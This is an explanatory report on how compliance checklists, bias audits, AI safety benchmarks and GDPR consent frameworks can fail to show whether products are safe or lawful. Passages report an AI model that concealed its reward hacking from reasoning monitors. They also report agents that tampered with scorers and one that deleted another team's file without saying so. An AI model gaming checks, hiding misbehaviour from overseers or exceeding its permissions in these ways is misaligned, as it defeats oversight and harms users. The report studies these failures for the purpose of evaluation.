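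z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. For the large employer, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.0216. Statisticians usually call a gap significant when z is above about 2. If men and women really had equal chances, a gap as large as the large employer's would turn up less than once in a hundred times, yet it passes. The small employer fails on a gap that chance would produce about a third of the time. (The formula is only approximate for groups of ten, but an exact test agrees that the gap is not significant.)

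If the small employer had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and it would have passed. The large employer could have turned down another 20 women and still passed. A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with a million applicants it would flag a gap too small to matter. An investigator would want to see both the ratio and the test result.

The ratio also depends on whether the developer counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool accepts 99 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is a comfortable 0.91, but the tool rejects women at ten times the rate of men.

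Under the rule, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. But the rule was never the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

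A lawsuit traditionally required more than an impact ratio. Knappenberger (2026) describes the steps in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The worker first had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical gap. The employer could reply that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. An impact ratio helps with only part of the first step, so the large employer could lose a case despite passing the rule, and the small one could win despite failing it.

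In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) found that popular fairness toolkits had written the four-fifths rule into their code and presented it as the measure of disparate impact. They object that this implies a judgement about what is permissible that the original rule did not make. A developer who sees a score of 0.85 against a minimum of 0.8 will probably move on, and the company then adopts the toolkit's threshold as its fairness policy without anyone there having chosen it.

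The default of 0.8 may now outlast the guidance behind it, because it will stay in each library until someone edits the code. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. That opinion does not bind the courts. The EEOC has since come close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

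### What a toolkit needs from its users

Researchers have also studied how toolkits affect their users. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked in their paper's title whether fairness toolkits bring "a checkbox culture", and looked for the factors that fragment how developers handle algorithmic harms. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined how toolkit designers imagine the work of AI ethics.

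The ranking tool shows why those assumptions matter. A library can compare the tool's results for men and women only if somebody has recorded each applicant's sex. If the comparison shows a disparity, somebody needs the authority to delay the sale. A junior developer may have neither the data nor the authority, and code can't provide them. The library also covers only the applicants in the file, so a blind applicant who gave up on an inaccessible form won't affect any ratio.

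Still, a small company without a statistician is better off with a crude check than with none. An impact ratio of 0.3 across thousands of applicants is a serious warning, and a free software library can calculate it in minutes. But a company is mistaken if it treats a ratio of 0.85 as proof that the tool is fair.

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) draws on expertise from several sectors to develop a "pro-justice" toolkit for complying with the AI Act.

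### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for requiring companies to calculate and publish impact ratios. Since July 2023, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law, which bans the use of automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants who live in the city that they use such a tool.

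The minimum audit requires only arithmetic. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the median if the tool scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, making separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

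Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no passing score. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might be breaking a discrimination law.

The median can also hide who a tool ranks at the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both groups get a perfect ratio of 1.0, even if the "top 5" the recruiter sees are all men. Gerchick and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or the American Civil Liberties Union, argue more generally that the audits' metrics do not match how employers use the tools. They also cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the law's definition of a hiring tool and its omission of disability, pregnancy and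 age.

### Why missing audits do not prove violations

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

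The other 95 per cent may not have been breaking the law. Some employers may not use such tools, and those that do have a lot of room to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers bought the same ranking tool and only one gave the ranking more weight than any other factor, only that employer would need an audit. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives the ranking. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

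They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors said in related interviews that many tools on the market break the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a discrimination case could cost far more, and publishing a bad ratio would help the plaintiff. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client that not publishing is the smaller financial risk. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

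Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the earlier, more favourable figure than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53 per cent. Some of those low ratios could be chance results for small groups, as with the employer that selected three women out of ten.

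Missing data make even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants never stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio would drop to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27. Using this kind of calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption about the missing applicants is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

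Some audits used invented test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when an employer has too few records, and the city set no requirements for the invented data. At least one auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Random scores will usually look fair across large groups, whatever the real tool does.

Software can speed up these calculations, but it doesn't solve any of these problems. The audit firm Eticas built a program to do them, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data reliability, the choice of metrics and the coverage of demographic groups among the difficulties. Another auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that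 firm had failed a tool.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was sent back to the employer with the complaint, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits.

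Six months earlier, the department's then commissioner had told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Because most test calls were misrouted, the low number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

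The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The 32 were among the few employers that had published anything, so the review could not show what the rest were doing.

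The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more accurate ones, but it would not stop an employer from using a badly skewed tool, because Local Law 144 sets no limit on how skewed a tool's results can be.

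### Automated evidence and the Delve allegations

Compliance-automation services raise a different problem, because they sell the evidence of compliance itself. Delve, a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, marketed AI-powered help with several kinds of certification, including SOC 2, an American scheme in which an outside auditor reports on a company's security controls.

In 2026, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous Substack article accused Delve of producing duplicate audit reports, inventing proof of security controls, and handing certification work to unaccredited foreign firms. Delve disputed the claims and said the reports resembled one another because they used standard industry templates. Several customers, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to rivals. Their departure does not confirm the allegations, since a customer might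 leave just to protect its reputation.

Delve's explanation is plausible for the similar wording, since two small companies with the same cloud provider and controls should get similar reports. But this similarity also means that a customer can't tell from a report's text whether anyone tested the controls. To find out, the customer would have to ask for the underlying evidence or run its own checks, which is the work the report was supposed to save.

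### Standards tied to insurance

Some newer private schemes try to give the certifier a financial reason to care what happens after the audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and combines it with audits and insurance. A company whose agent meets the standard gets a certificate to show customers and can buy insurance against losses the agent causes.

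In principle, this is a better incentive than a one-off fee. An insurer that approves a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to test how often the agent fails and to charge more when the results are poor. Over time, the insurer could learn from its claims records which checklist items reduce losses, which OWASP's incident data could not show.

This works only if whoever sets the standard bears a good part of the losses. A firm that earns commission on each policy and passes the risk to other insurers gains from certifying more agents, like any other certifier. Insurers also have few past claims to help them price AI failures, so they will rely heavily on judgement when setting early premiums. And insurers pay only when someone makes a claim, so they have little financial reason to look for bias that rejected applicants never discover.

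## What passing a checklist says about safety

An insurer pricing cover for an AI agent and an employer buying the ranking tool both know that some products on the market are unsafe. They want to know how much less likely a product is to be unsafe if it has passed the check. Doctors face the same question with screening tests, and the arithmetic they use also works for checklists.

The detection rate is the share of unsafe systems that fail the check. The false alarm rate is the share of safe systems that fail it. The base rate is the share of systems that were unsafe before the check. A false pass is an unsafe system that passes.

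### The numbers behind a pass

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe and that the check wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 900 safe systems, 45 fail and 855 pass. How many of the 100 unsafe systems pass depends on the check's detection rate.

| Detection rate | Unsafe systems that pass | All systems that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |
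| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

Before any check, a buyer choosing at random had a 10 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system. If the checklist catches 30 per cent of unsafe systems, choosing only among systems that pass cuts that chance by about a quarter, but if it catches 10 per cent, the chance hardly changes.

In the first row, the check fails safe and unsafe systems equally often, so a pass gives no information about safety. A pass can even be evidence that a system is unsafe. If the check caught only 2 per cent of the unsafe systems, 10.3 per cent of those that passed would be unsafe. A checklist of documents could have this effect if careful small firms failed for lack of paperwork while careless large firms passed because they had a department to produce it. Sellers of worse products may also be more eager to apply for a seal.

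For any base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the unsafe share of the systems that pass is:

b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The share of passed systems that are unsafe depends heavily on the base rate. If only one system in 100 is unsafe, the check with a 30 per cent detection rate leaves 0.7 per cent of passed systems unsafe. The certifier could truthfully advertise that more than 99 per cent of its certified products are safe, even though 99 per cent of all systems were safe before the check. If half of all systems are unsafe, the same check leaves 42 per cent of passed systems unsafe.

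A buyer can learn more from a fail than from a pass. If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a check fails 30 of them along with 45 safe systems, a fail raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 10 to 40 per cent, while a pass lowers it by less than three percentage points. But buyers mostly see passes, because sellers have little reason to publish a fail.

### What would have to be measured

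A certifier knows how many systems it passed, but not how many of those are unsafe. Finding out requires a definition of "unsafe" that does not come from the checklist, such as a limit on how often a ranking tool places well-qualified disabled applicants below less qualified ones. Someone then has to measure how often this happens, including in tools that passed.

Too few systems passed to tell, by testing a random sample of them, whether the unsafe share is 7.6 per cent or 10 per cent. By the usual statistical conventions, that would take a sample of about 1,100 systems, and only 925 passed.

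It takes much less work to test the check on 50 systems known to be unsafe, such as ranking tools in which engineers have planted a fault. A check with a 30 per cent detection rate would catch about 15 of them, and one with a 10 per cent rate about five. If the check caught 15, its true detection rate would probably be between 19 and 44 per cent, a wide range but enough to rule out 10 or 90. However, engineers plant the faults they can think of, which may be easier to catch than real ones. The certifier also needs to run the check on some safe systems to learn its false alarm rate.

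Researchers already do something like this with software that looks for cheating by AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It still treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST also used an automated tool, and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported from the tool's findings. This guards against false alarms, but NIST warns that the tool may have missed other cases.

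A large share of passes can turn out to be invalid when someone checks them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, found that 37.1 per cent of all passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating.

### Items that measure something else

A check may have a low detection rate because its items measure the wrong property. Researchers call this a problem of validity. Suppose a list asks whether the ranking tool refuses an explicit instruction to exclude women. The tool refuses every time, so the seller ticks the item. The same tool might still rank women lower when a recruiter asks for the five best CVs. Refusals are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of how the tool ranks applicants in response to an ordinary request.

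Benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, measure what a system does, but many safety benchmarks have the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of about 210 of them, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Researchers first turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, and meaning can get lost at both steps. Only 38 per cent of the benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, external regulations or societal standards.

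Two standard checks of validity are whether scores from tests of the same property agree and whether scores from tests of different properties avoid tracking each other too closely. Safety benchmarks have trouble with both. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reviews earlier work that found substantial disagreement among these benchmarks, and cites a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many of them correlate strongly with general capability.

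If so, a developer could raise its "safety" score just by training a more capable model. Some of the improvement may be real, since a model that understands requests better may also be better at spotting harmful ones. But a buyer could not tell from the score whether the developer had done any work on safety, and a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the two tests to 56 benchmarks and identifies places where safety benchmarks don't fully measure the concepts they are supposed to. It notes that opponents of safety evaluation could misuse these findings, which are meant to improve the benchmarks.

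It is sometimes unclear whether a test has a single property to measure. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A HarmBench score can measure a general tendency to refuse such requests only if models have that tendency and it alone determines their answers. A model might refuse requests about weapons because they contain familiar words, but help with fraud because the request sounds like office work. Its average score would then depend on how many requests of each kind the test contained.

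*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still systematically miss part of what it is supposed to measure. This matters for the European standards because reproducibility is one of the Commission's criteria for tests. Two laboratories could run the refusal test on the ranking tool, get identical results, and both reach the wrong conclusion about bias.

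Small differences in scores can also be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A checklist with a pass mark of 80 on a benchmark that lacks these checks may pass a system that scores 81 and fail one that scores 79 when there is no real difference between them.

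### Items that cover too little

A checklist item can also measure the right property in too few situations. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times, so the team could compare several ways of scoring the same answers.

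For the five best models, the results depended heavily on the scoring:

- They were certain to get at least one answer right when they had four tries at each question in a family.
- On a single try at one question, they were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time.
- They got all 16 answers in a family right (four questions, four tries each) 85.8 per cent of the time on average.

A checklist item could use any of these measures. The model would get full marks on "the model can do the task" and pass "the model is 95 per cent accurate", but a requirement to be right every time would reveal a failure in about one family in seven.

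The models' mistakes also cluster on particular questions. If a model that is right 97 per cent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is much higher. Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of wrong answers across all the models, so a test set without pictures would miss most of these errors, however many times a laboratory repeated it.

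These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. The benchmark tests elementary skills, which are not safety properties in themselves. The gap between single and repeated tries would matter for safety if the ranking tool were built on a language model, because the same applicant could make the top 5 in one run and miss it in the next, and a seller that ran each test CV only once would not detect this.

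Safety benchmarks have a related gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 68 per cent of the benchmarks it surveyed test isolated exchanges, in which the model answers a single message. These exchanges poorly represent how a model is used when it works as an agent for hours, or when a user keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that one evaluation at launch is not enough, because developers update their models and the data those models work with changes over time. But they add that repeating the full evaluation after each change can be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to specify what companies should monitor continuously and test periodically, and which changes call for a formal reassessment.

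Gaps in a checklist's coverage limit its detection rate, however good the individual items are. Suppose the list catches every system with a fault it covers, but only 40 of the 100 unsafe systems have such a fault. The other 60 would fail only as often as safe systems do, one time in 20. About 57 unsafe systems would therefore pass, making up 6.2 per cent of all passes. Making the existing items stricter would not help catch them.

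### Items that companies and models learn to satisfy

A valid checklist item with good coverage can still stop working once passing it brings a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on one of its recent models. The company's full report gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model uses a shortcut to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can read it to look for hacking.

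Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of hacking-related words fell by 61 per cent during the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone counting the hacking-related words would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better.

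If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. In a similar run in which Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning is what stopped the model from mentioning them.

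Companies can learn to satisfy a checklist without making their products safer, even if no one intends to deceive. A seller that fails an item will look for the cheapest way to pass it, whether or not that improves safety.

Suppose the check in the table has a detection rate of 90 per cent and passes 865 of the 1,000 systems. Over the next year, the sellers of 60 unsafe systems that failed change their products. If they satisfy the checklist items without making the systems safer, the check passes 925 systems, of which 7.6 per cent are unsafe. If they make all 60 safe, it passes about 922, because it still wrongly fails a few of the newly safe systems, and only 1.1 per cent of those that pass are unsafe. The pass rate rises from 86.5 per cent to about 92 per cent in both cases, so a regulator looking only at that rate could not tell which had happened.

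One defence is to keep the test questions secret. Kelly and colleagues hold back about 80 per cent of theirs, and the AI security company Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. A standard can't be entirely secret, because companies need to know what the law expects of them. But it could publish the property being tested and the limit while a laboratory kept the test CVs private, much as learner drivers know the rules of the road but not the route of the test. Most process requirements contain nothing that could be kept secret, because a seller has to know which document to write.

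### One company, two very different models

A management-system certificate covers a company, not its products, so it can't reflect differences between those products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that launched in December 2026, shows how large those differences can be. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

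The cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The margins of error are wide, running from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1, but they are too small to account for a gap of nearly 55 points.

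If Google had a management-system certificate covering its work on both models, the certificate would be equally valid for each. A customer who would accept an agent that cheats in one run out of 12, but not one that cheats in most runs, could not use the certificate to choose between the models. The certifier could not solve this by being stricter, because suspending the certificate would count against both models.

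Google (2025), an update on the company's responsible AI work, lists certification of its Gemini app among its achievements. The update was published in February 2025, before either of these models existed, and the certification is for an app rather than a model. A company that builds its own agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash may never use the app, so it would have to read the certificate to see which standard, services and activities it covers.

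A certificate might still help buyers choose between companies, but this is hard to check because, as Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* notes, no public dataset shows who is adopting which standards. Even with a full list, there are so few leading developers that one or two unusual companies could decide the result of a comparison. The paper cites Anthropic among the users of ISO/IEC 42001, and the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic's own models cheated at rates from 4.1 per cent to 14.1 per cent, the highest being Claude Opus 5, which makes it harder to credit the standard for the low rates.

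The models' ranking also depends on which property is tested. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injections hidden in the material an agent reads. A low cheating rate, like ISO/IEC 42001, therefore does not certify general safety. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

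### Whether certificates were ever meant to rate models

Defenders of management-system standards can reply that nobody designed them to compare models. Since no single limit would suit every sector, Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for the process and separate sector standards that set specific measures and limits.

Drawing on 50 interviews with standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar division of labour. They think the traditional bodies should deal with well-established problems and work with newer, faster organisations on detailed technical specifications.

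Good management may also have effects that a single test can't show. A company that takes its management system seriously should measure how often its agents cheat, notice a rate of 62.8 per cent and try to reduce it in later models. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, which is consistent with such an improvement, although the scores do not show what caused it.

This is a fair defence of the standards, but a much weaker one of a buyer or regulator that accepts a management certificate as evidence about a particular product. In Bisconti and Galisai's scheme, the limits come from the sector standards, so a product with no sector standard has only the process half of the evidence. An employer choosing a ranking tool could ask for both a certificate for the seller's management and a measured error rate for the exact version on sale. The certificate would then give the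 employer some reason to expect the seller to repeat the measurement after the next update.

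## Data protection: consent banners and privacy seals

Loading a thousand websites is easier than buying and testing a thousand ranking tools, so researchers have been able to check whether sites that adopted the advertising industry's consent standard respected their visitors' choices. The law behind that standard is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

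### What the GDPR requires

A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and consent is one of several. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove that the person consented. The older ePrivacy Directive also requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads non-essential cookies, the small files that can identify a browser. In October 2019 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a pre-ticked box is not consent.

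This is more concrete than the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy", but it is still open to interpretation. The French regulator insists that refusing must be as easy as accepting. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) quotes guidance from the Italian regulator that discourages giving both choices an equal path.

The GDPR also has rules for industry lists. Under Articles 40 and 41, a trade association can draft a code of conduct, but a regulator has to approve it. Articles 42 and 43 provide for voluntary certification against criteria approved by a regulator or the European board of regulators. Neither route creates a presumption of conformity. A company can use an approved code or a certificate as one element in showing that it complies, and a regulator must consider both when it sets a fine, but the company remains fully responsible. The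 consent standard now found across the web spread without a regulator's approval under Article 40.

### How the advertising framework passes on a choice

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, published its Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) in April 2018. A single web page may load material from dozens of advertising companies that the visitor never sees, and the framework gives them a common way to learn what the visitor agreed to. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, describe how version 1.1 worked:

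1. Advertising companies register with IAB Europe and declare which of five standard purposes they want data for. By October 2019, 550 had registered.
2. The publisher of a website installs a consent platform, a service that shows visitors a banner.
3. The platform turns the visitor's answer into a consent string, a short code that lists the permitted companies and purposes and identifies the platform.
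4. It stores the string in the visitor's browser, sometimes in a cookie that other sites' platforms can read too.
5. Advertising companies ask the platform for the string, or receive it along with a request from the page.
6. Each company checks whether the string includes it and its purposes.

When a visitor refuses consent, sites still contact advertising companies as usual, attach a string recording the refusal, and trust the recipients to discard the data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls this reliance on trust a fundamental design flaw. A researcher can read the string in the browser but can't see what happens on an advertiser's servers.

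Publishers had understandable reasons to treat following the framework as compliance. IAB Europe presented it as a way to "interpret and comply with EU rules", and a small newspaper could hardly negotiate consent terms with 550 companies. Firms that sold consent platforms also told sites that installing one would make them compliant. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) calls that claim questionable. Departing from the framework was therefore difficult, but for a list to become the working definition of compliance, regulators must also accept that following it is enough, and no regulator had agreed to that.

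### What the regulator and the courts decided

The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 on 2 February 2022, after complaints going back to 2019. It held that the association was itself a controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. According to IAPP's *Belgian DPA fines IAB Europe 250K euros over consent framework GDPR violations*, the association had no legal basis for its processing, no data protection officer, no impact assessment and no register of processing activities. Most GDPR checklists would include all four. The law firm Stibbe's *Digital Law Up(to)date* reports that authorities from 19 countries had approved the decision beforehand.

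IAB Europe (2022) told its members that nothing in the regulator's decision suggested consent pop-ups were illegal as such. It also appealed, arguing that it was a small association that merely offered companies a standard. The Brussels Market Court found procedural faults in the decision and sent two questions to the EU Court of Justice.

That court answered in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that the consent string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also found that IAB Europe is a joint controller, so it shares responsibility with the companies using its framework even though it can't see their data. The court left the Belgian court to verify the facts. As SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF* describes, it also held that IAB Europe is not responsible for what companies do after recording a visitor's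 preferences, unless it influenced that as well.

The Market Court gave its final ruling on 14 May 2025, and both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) said the court had annulled the 2022 decision. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, denied this in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*. The passages they quote show that the court annulled the decision to the extent of its procedural faults, but then supplied the missing reasoning itself and reached the same result. It upheld the fine and the findings of infringement within the framework. IAB Europe won one point of substance, because the court rejected the finding that it was also responsible for processing entirely within OpenRTB, the protocol for auctioning advertising space.

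The court held that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing the consent strings, but Sirdata, which sells a consent platform, announced that the ruling "confirms the full legality" of the framework. A publisher that relied on Sirdata for legal news would have been badly misinformed.

The case also suggests when writing a checklist can make its author liable. The Brussels judges emphasised that companies in the framework had to process data in a set way and that IAB Europe could enforce its rules against them. A body such as OWASP, which publishes top-ten lists but has no power over their readers, would be in a different position.

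The ruling concerned version 2.0 of the framework, which has since changed. Earlier studies had found advertisers using "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not need consent, to ignore refusals on more than 70 per cent of the sites sampled. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports that version 2.2 closed that loophole after pressure from regulators. The framework also survives within the advertising industry's newer international standard, whose own string can contain a TCF string.

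### What the banners recorded

In September 2019, while the framework was spreading, Matte and colleagues crawled 22,949 websites, mostly European, and found 1,426 with a TCF banner. Their software requested each site's consent string as an advertiser would. On 141 sites, about one in ten, the string recorded consent even though nobody had touched the banner.

They then checked 560 of the banners by hand. On 38 sites they found no way to refuse. Another 508 allowed refusal, but 236 of these had preselected options, and 27 recorded consent to all five purposes after the researchers had refused. In total, 304 of the 560 sites (54 per cent) had at least one suspected violation. The team calls the violations "suspected" because only a court could settle each case.

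Some of these sites were breaking the industry's own rules as well as the law, because the framework required platforms to record consent only after a clear action by the visitor. A stricter reading of the same list would have identified them. But an advertiser that received a string could not tell real consent from invented consent, so a false record passed every later check.

The researchers also found that sites made an average of 23 requests to known tracking companies before the visitor did anything, 40 after the visitor accepted and 29 after the visitor refused. The increase after a refusal is possibly because some scripts run once the visitor answers, whatever the answer is.

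Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, looked at design instead of records. They searched the 10,000 most popular UK websites for the five leading consent platforms and managed to analyse 680 sites, using three tests that they drew from the law:

- The visitor has to take a clear action to consent. About a third of the sites failed, some by treating scrolling or simply visiting as agreement.
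- Rejecting everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything. Only 12.6 per cent passed.
- No optional box is ticked in advance. On 56.2 per cent of the sites, at least one was.

Only 80 sites, or 11.8 per cent, passed all three tests. That figure is an upper limit on compliance, because the tests did not check colours, wording or whether the site did what it promised. Four of the five platforms had at least one client whose banner passed, so their software could produce a lawful design, but most clients used other designs.

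Banner design changes what people choose. In an experiment by the same team, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them different banners as they browsed. Removing "reject all" from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small and mostly students and graduates, but each person saw several designs, so differences between people can't explain the effect. A site that hid the button would collect more strings recording consent, and advertisers would take them to mean that more people were happy to be tracked.

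### Whether enforcement changed the banners

At the end of 2021 the French regulator sanctioned Google and Meta for banners that lacked a reject button on the same layer as the accept button. Google then changed its banner across the EU. To see what other sites did, Dimova and colleagues rebuilt old web pages from two internet archives and followed 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout. In September 2018, 2.94 per cent of them offered both accept and reject. By September 2024, 30.66 per cent did, with the fastest growth in 2022 and 2024.

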